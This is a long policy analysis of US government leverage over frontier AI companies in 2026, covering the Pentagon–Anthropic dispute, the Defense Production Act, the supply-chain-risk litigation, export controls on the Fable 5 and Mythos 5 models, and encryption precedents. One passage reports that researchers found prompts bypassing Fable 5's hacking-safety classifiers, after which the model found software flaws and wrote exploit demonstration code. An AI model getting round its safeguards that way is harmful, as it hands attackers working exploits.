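Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should write the disputed limits into law. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he says nobody has settled whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set those limits. A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a usage policy, and the company would not have to police its customer. But Congress would have to be willing to legislate, and a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little if the executive decides what is unlawful.

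### The June 2026 directive

President Trump set general terms for AI purchases in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a directive to the military and intelligence agencies that he signed on 5 June 2026. He ordered them to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

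The order covers the capability to interfere as well as the act. A vendor that hosts a model can switch it off even if its contract forbids this. An agency that took the order literally would therefore have to move its important systems off commercial interfaces and into classified clouds or onto its own hardware. The phrase "contractual clauses" gives agencies an easier way to comply, and it is unclear how many will go further.

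The directive also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. They can end a contract "for convenience," in which case the government normally pays for work already done, or "for default," which treats the company as having failed its obligations and can leave it liable for the cost of a replacement. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing.

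Other parts of the directive are meant to make vendors replaceable. Trump gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also asked for a plan for secure government computing facilities, special hiring of technical staff and a reserve of outside AI experts. The directive offers willing companies help with vetting staff, physical security and defence against distillation.

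In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects the memorandum's policy to become contract requirements. A classified annex was due by 3 September, so some of the terms may never be public. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights "lip service."

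### Who depends on whom

Nguyen describes the United States as a major customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." A vendor can refuse a use, raise its price, retire a model or go bankrupt. To change supplier, an agency has to test the replacement, connect it to its own systems and retrain its staff. Dependence also grows with use. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand assured access and the right to override a vendor once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics.

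Selling to a government is also risky for the vendor, because a government can cancel the contract and also investigate the company, restrict its exports, withhold its staff's security clearances or warn other contractors away from it. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk," a label usually associated with foreign threats.

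In purely financial terms, the vendors seem to depend less on the government than it depends on them. A contract capped at $200 million matters little to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors, and the company could bear to lose it entirely. The danger to vendors comes from the government's other powers, and from private customers who also sell to the Pentagon and may be afraid to keep using the product.

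The events of 2026 suggest that neither side can easily do without the other. If the reports about Mythos are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using an Anthropic model months after the department began its dispute with the company. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology. The waivers in Trump's directive imply that agencies may sometimes need a supplier they are supposed to drop.

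Having several suppliers helps the government only if their terms differ. If one accepts "any lawful use," the others have to relax their terms or lose the work, and the government gains the right to decide how it uses the systems without having to force any company.

### Models that need no vendor's consent

When an agency runs an open-weight model itself, no company can switch the model off, read the agency's questions or take the model back. Trump's directive tells agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" technology, and American developers have published suitable models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025.

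An open-weight model can still come with a licence that restricts its use. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. That month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had already built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to stop it.

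Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models and come without a vendor's support. An agency that uses them also depends on a developer to publish the next version. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and the American military would have good reason to keep those off its networks.

An agency benefits from being able to switch to an open-weight model, even if it never does. If its vendor withdraws, the agency loses only the difference in capability between the vendor's model and the best open-weight model it is willing to trust. That difference may be small for translating documents, but it may be the whole reason an agency buys a model to find unknown flaws in foreign networks. Vendors therefore probably have the most leverage over the agencies with the most secret work.

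## Forcing a company to supply its model

A government that can't agree terms with a vendor can find another one or use its legal powers to get the terms it wants. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use two such powers against Anthropic. An order under the Defense Production Act might have forced the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. A "supply chain risk" designation would shut it out of defence work for refusing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose the designation, and courts in San Francisco and Washington have since reached opposite results in Anthropic's challenges to it.

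### How the talks failed

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and even allowed offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes these prohibitions as purely contractual, and the monitoring in Claude Gov could not block a request.

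In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, agencies already buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records on millions of people.

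Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (DoW), the name the Pentagon now uses. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing the D[oW]'s expertise in conducting its operations." He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law." He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, if an officer had to call a supplier during an operation, the officer would depend on the supplier's answer, and a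 military could reasonably object to that.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

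President Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

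Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, the "all lawful purposes" contract described earlier. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the contract's protections "safety theater." A few days later OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI got some of the wording Anthropic had wanted, after accepting the principle that the government may do whatever the law allows.

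Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter. He emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### The Defense Production Act, part by part

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry towards military needs. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

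The Defense Production Act's best-known power is the priority order. The president may require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before other work. If a steelmaker has promised plate to a naval shipyard and to a property developer, the shipyard's "rated" order goes first and the developer waits. The company still gets paid, but it may not charge the government more than it charges a comparable customer. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. A court can also order the company to comply.

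Allocation goes further, because the president may himself distribute materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. He could, for instance, reserve some of a cloud company's chips for military work. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

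The Act also lets officials collect information by demanding reports and records or by inspecting premises. President Biden relied on this power in an October 2023 executive order that covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which would take 10,000 H200 chips about nine and a half months at 40% of their rated speed. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights, how they protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. Critics objected to using a law about wartime production for this, since the government wasn't ordering any production. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule for quarterly reports. The order had given the government some information about frontier models but no right to use or direct them.

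### What an order could demand

Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on how far such an order could go. That probably depends on which of four things he asked for.

An order for the model Anthropic already sold would be the easiest to defend. Claude Gov was ready, and Anthropic had been selling it to the same customer for a year. There is also a precedent from January 2001, during California's energy crisis, when the federal government used the Act and a natural gas law to make gas companies keep supplying a utility that they feared could not pay.

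Removing the two limits would be harder, even though they were only written terms and lifting them would need no engineering. The regulations let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale." Anthropic could say that its usage policy is such a term and that every customer accepts one. The government could answer that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the Pentagon, so the terms were hardly fixed. It could also argue that an allocation order comes with whatever conditions the president sets. The same regulations allow the Commerce Department to override a company's grounds for rejection, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to let an official rewrite a contract.

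A demand for the weights would meet a stronger objection. The Act covers "products" and "technical information," and a weight file could count as either. But Anthropic does not sell anyone a copy of its weights to keep, and the regulations let a company refuse to supply something it does not offer. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A company's lawyers would argue that permanently transferring its most valuable asset amounts to a requisition. The government could reply that Anthropic would keep its original and be paid a fair price for the copy.

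The last possibility is an order to train a new version, for example one that no longer refused certain targeting tasks. The Act's definition of services includes "development," and the president may direct an order to anyone he finds capable of carrying it out. In 2020 Trump used the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the Act would work against a company that objects. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the government can order Anthropic to do the work but can't order a particular engineer to stay there and do it.

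### Would forced retraining be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things they don't believe. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Some lower courts have treated computer source code as protected expression. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written statement of principles, and its staff write examples and judge answers by those principles. An order to retrain Claude could require them to write and reward answers they think are wrong, which seems much like the web designer's complaint.

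Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple said that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the court never ruled on that argument.

The government has good answers to the objection that this would be compelled speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold funds from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the school's. Officials who ordered a model for a classified network would read its output there, and the public would neither see that output nor attribute it to Anthropic. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

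The speech argument is therefore strongest against an order to retrain a model and weak against an order to deliver an existing one. It hardly applies to a demand for weights, because the government's own engineers could then do the retraining and no Anthropic employee would have to write anything. This gives officials a reason to demand the weights instead, although the Act's text offers less support for doing so.

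### The supply-chain designation

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws for a different problem. In 2010 it worried that the global electronics trade left the military open to attack through its own equipment, such as a network switch with a hidden entry point for a foreign intelligence service. It allowed the defence secretary to exclude a risky source from sensitive systems without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. In 2018 the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act gave agencies similar powers with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic, which as of September 2026 was the only American company to have been designated a supply-chain risk.

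Under a Defense Production Act priority order, the government gets the product and the company gets paid. The designation instead makes the government give up the product and the company lose customers, so its value as leverage comes from the threat of using it or from the example it sets for other vendors.

The losses can far exceed the value of the original contract. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

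Other contractors had to work out what the designation required of them. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred a caterer at an army base from using Claude. It would also have barred Google and Amazon, which both sell to the Pentagon, from selling Anthropic computing power, and Anthropic might have been unable to operate. The 2010 law is much narrower. It covers sensitive military systems and equipment bought for them, and excludes equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. Trade associations told the court that contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen while their members tried to find out whether the announcement or the law's narrower limits applied.

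### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin blocked the measures in San Francisco on 26 March. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

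| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to, extract data from or otherwise manipulate covered technology |
| Ruling | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September 2026) |
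| Effect | Designation void, along with the wider bans on agencies and contractors | Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither. The government's remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." She also thought Hegseth's two threats undermined each other, since using the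 Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

That last point is weaker than it looks. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a military would worry most about an unreliable supplier that it could not easily replace. Her argument is better as evidence of motive, because officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to propose forcing a company they suspected to keep supplying them.

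The judges in Washington focused on the wording of the 2018 law. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions," but wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the department thought it had paid for.

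This addresses a real concern, because the company can't reach a deployed copy but does train the next one. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box," as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The weakness of the reading is that it also covers a drone maker that programs its aircraft to stay away from airports, since that changes what the aircraft will do. The government would still have to show a significant risk before excluding the drone maker, but it would not have to show hostility.

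Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings differ mostly because they use different definitions, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's. But the courts conflict over retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the Washington majority rejected that claim.

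Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, accusing the majority of turning a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, having reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,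 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

The Pentagon's best argument does not depend on either statute. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Anthropic would presumably agree that a company may decline, since it had offered to leave. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. If the Pentagon had let the contract end, there might have been very little to litigate.

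### What the Pentagon got

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He complained that the terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two limits Lin described. After nine months, the department had not obtained the unrestricted model it had demanded and no longer had the restricted one.

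The ban did not stop Anthropic from going public either. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq the day before Michael's interview and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the price rose 17% on the first day. But Lin's injunction had kept the harshest measures suspended since March, so the listing does not show that a company could survive them. Hegseth's February announcement might have put Anthropic out of business if it had been fully enforced.

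The threat's effect on other vendors is harder to judge. Hegseth told Anthropic that many competitors had never raised the same concerns, which suggests they would have accepted his terms anyway. But the trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and a company with that fear may drop an objection before voicing it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, however, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor.

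Meanwhile, Anthropic was helping the government voluntarily. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, which is how they learned what it could do, and gave some agencies access to it. It also paid for work on securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The government could not have obtained this help so easily through an order under the Defense Production Act, because officials can only use a rated order to request something they already know exists.

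An order might well have secured a working copy of Claude Gov, which would be valuable in a war because nobody could switch it off. But the copy would have become outdated, like the stolen copies discussed earlier, and the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's staff to replace it. Those staff could have resigned or done only what the order specified. A priority order can set a delivery date and a price, but it is hard to see how anyone could write one for research that has not happened yet.

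The government's lawyers argued in court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever the contract allowed. A company forced to supply its model would have the same opportunity and a stronger motive. The department tests each new Claude model before using it, and the record Lin reviewed contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change. If the government relied on the tests to make a compelled model safe to use, it would weaken its argument about Claude.

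## Controlling release by export order, secrecy law and review

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not tell quickly which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order restricted other people's use of Anthropic's technology, whereas in February the Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on its own use. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models, so officials used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

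### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of approved partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. An official also told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic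 to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States who were not citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Its older models stayed online.

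Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It said the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

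Anthropic's later tests supported its main point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

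The government had some reason to worry, because someone who finds one gap in a strong model's safeguards may find others. Anthropic had also spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," wrote Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. The department has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

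On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

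In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on standards for future releases. It also said it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, have its staff work alongside the government's testers, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

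Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Whether an AI's answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

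The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that risk helping the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide. The military intelligence rule is a poor fit for ordinary foreign users of Fable 5, such as a Canadian accountant asking about a spreadsheet.

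American law also treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If Anthropic gives the weight file to a French engineer in San Francisco who is not a permanent resident, that counts as an export to France, because she has received the technology itself. If she only asks Fable 5 a question, she receives text, not the weights or code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it.

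The government could reply that distillation blurs the difference between using a model and receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can, with great effort, partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on transfers inside the United States excludes object code. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But that would justify blocking only certain answers, and Lutnick had restricted both models entirely.

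The law is much clearer about weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Commerce could probably stop Anthropic from sending its weights abroad or letting foreign staff handle them. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Strict controls would hurt the laboratories badly, since many of their researchers are foreign, and might lock out the people needed to repair a faulty safeguard. They would also do little about weights that are already public, because the regulations largely exempt published software.

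### The older secrecy laws

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, while secrecy laws can stop its owner from disclosing it to anyone without permission. The United States has three main secrecy laws, all of which are poorly suited to AI.

| Tool | What brings information under it | A private laboratory's weights | Its research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Restricted data", Atomic Energy Act | The subject, whoever produced the information | Possibly, if the model holds nuclear weapons data; untested | Only nuclear work |
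| Secrecy order, Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application | Hardly ever, since companies keep weights as trade secrets | A method the laboratory tries to patent |
| Classification | Government ownership, production for the government, or government control | A version made for an agency or trained on its secrets | Work the government funds or controls |

The Atomic Energy Act has the widest reach. Since 1946 it has covered data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of nuclear material. Such data is "born secret", meaning the law applies from the moment someone works it out, even if that person is a private citizen with no government contract. Disclosing it with intent to harm the United States can bring life imprisonment. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.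 The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law is constitutional.

A model might learn enough physics and engineering to reconstruct secret design information from public sources. The government could then argue that its weights contain restricted data, even though nobody could locate the data in the file. This is a real possibility, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. But the Act gives no basis for controlling a model because it is good at hacking or AI research. Congress would have to create a new category for that, and a "born secret" rule for AI would make ordinary research a crime until officials cleared it.

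Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies inspect patent applications. If they think publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year and the office can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation for the order, but can be imprisoned for up to two years for breaking it. Several thousand orders are in force, some of them on inventions that received no government money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he had designed. The government withdrew it within months, after public protest. A laboratory can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, and laboratories already keep most of their best techniques secret instead of patenting them.

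The government can classify information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce. The military add-on described earlier, which the Pentagon paid for and trained on secret data, could be classified from the start, while the company's general model would not be. Officials can also classify their own findings about a private model. A company might then learn that its model had failed a government test, but most of its engineers might lack the clearance to find out why.

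### Encryption in the 1990s

Girnus also said in June that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. The encryption disputes are the closest precedent for attempts to control powerful software that private companies sell to the public, and they involved several of the tools governments might use on AI.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could buy in the United States had about $3\times10^{26}$ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message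 in eight days using about 120 computers.

The Clipper chip was meant to give the government access to encrypted telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it, and President Clinton's administration announced it in April 1993. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's secret key, and police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the data that identified the chip, so that the call stayed encrypted but the police could not find the right key. Few buyers outside the government wanted a telephone that officials could unlock, and the project soon ended.

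The administration then offered to let companies export stronger 56-bit encryption from the end of 1996 if they promised to develop products from which the authorities could recover the keys. Commerce's settlement with Anthropic similarly gave the company permission to sell in return for helping the government.

Meanwhile, encryption software spread abroad despite the restrictions. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later edition and rebuilt the working program from them.

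Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 the appeals court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or proper court review.

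That ruling never became binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the administration loosened the rules so that companies could export most consumer encryption after a single government review. By then more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to lift the limits, and American software companies were complaining about losing sales to foreign rivals. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

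### What carries over to weights

Bernstein's speech argument is weaker for model weights. He wrote his program himself, and other cryptographers could read it to learn his method. No person writes a model's weights or can read them that way, so they are closer to object code, and the appeals court declined to say whether object code was speech. Research papers and training code have a much stronger claim to protection as speech. A laboratory might still argue that a model expresses its staff's choices, as Anthropic could if ordered to retrain Claude, but judges could easily treat a weight file as a machine.

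His procedural argument applies better here. The appeals court objected that officials decided case by case, with no clear standard and no prompt way to challenge their decisions. Lutnick's letter had the same faults. But a laboratory could use this argument only if it first persuaded a court that the order restricted speech.

A frontier model is also far easier to restrict than PGP was, as long as it stays on its developer's computers. Nobody could recall PGP once it had spread, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours. The weights are also too large to smuggle out in a book, since a one-terabyte file printed at two characters per byte and 4,000 characters per page would fill 500 million pages. But the developer loses control if the weights get onto the internet.

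The problem of foreign substitutes has changed much less. American limits on Fable 5 couldn't stop anyone from using Kimi, just as earlier limits on encryption couldn't stop programmers abroad from writing their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two American policy analysts, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though governments can regulate it at home. Their argument is weakest for a model with abilities that no foreign model matches. Mythos 5 may have had such abilities, but the behaviour Amazon reported was not one of them.

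### Review before release

Ten days before the June letter, Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a scheme in which companies could give officials up to 30 days to examine certain advanced models before any other trusted partner received them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or permits. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models the scheme covers.

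Critics said the letter made a mockery of the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI seems to have understood this already. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

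Review before release also doesn't guarantee that officials won't order another model's removal. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Officials still ordered its removal three days after release because of a technique that someone else had found. A 30-day review can catch serious dangers, but millions of users will try things that testers didn't. A company whose model passes would reasonably want some assurance that officials won't change their minds over a minor finding, but the order of 2 June provides none.

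On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor for each company and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it, and it gives the government no power over releases.

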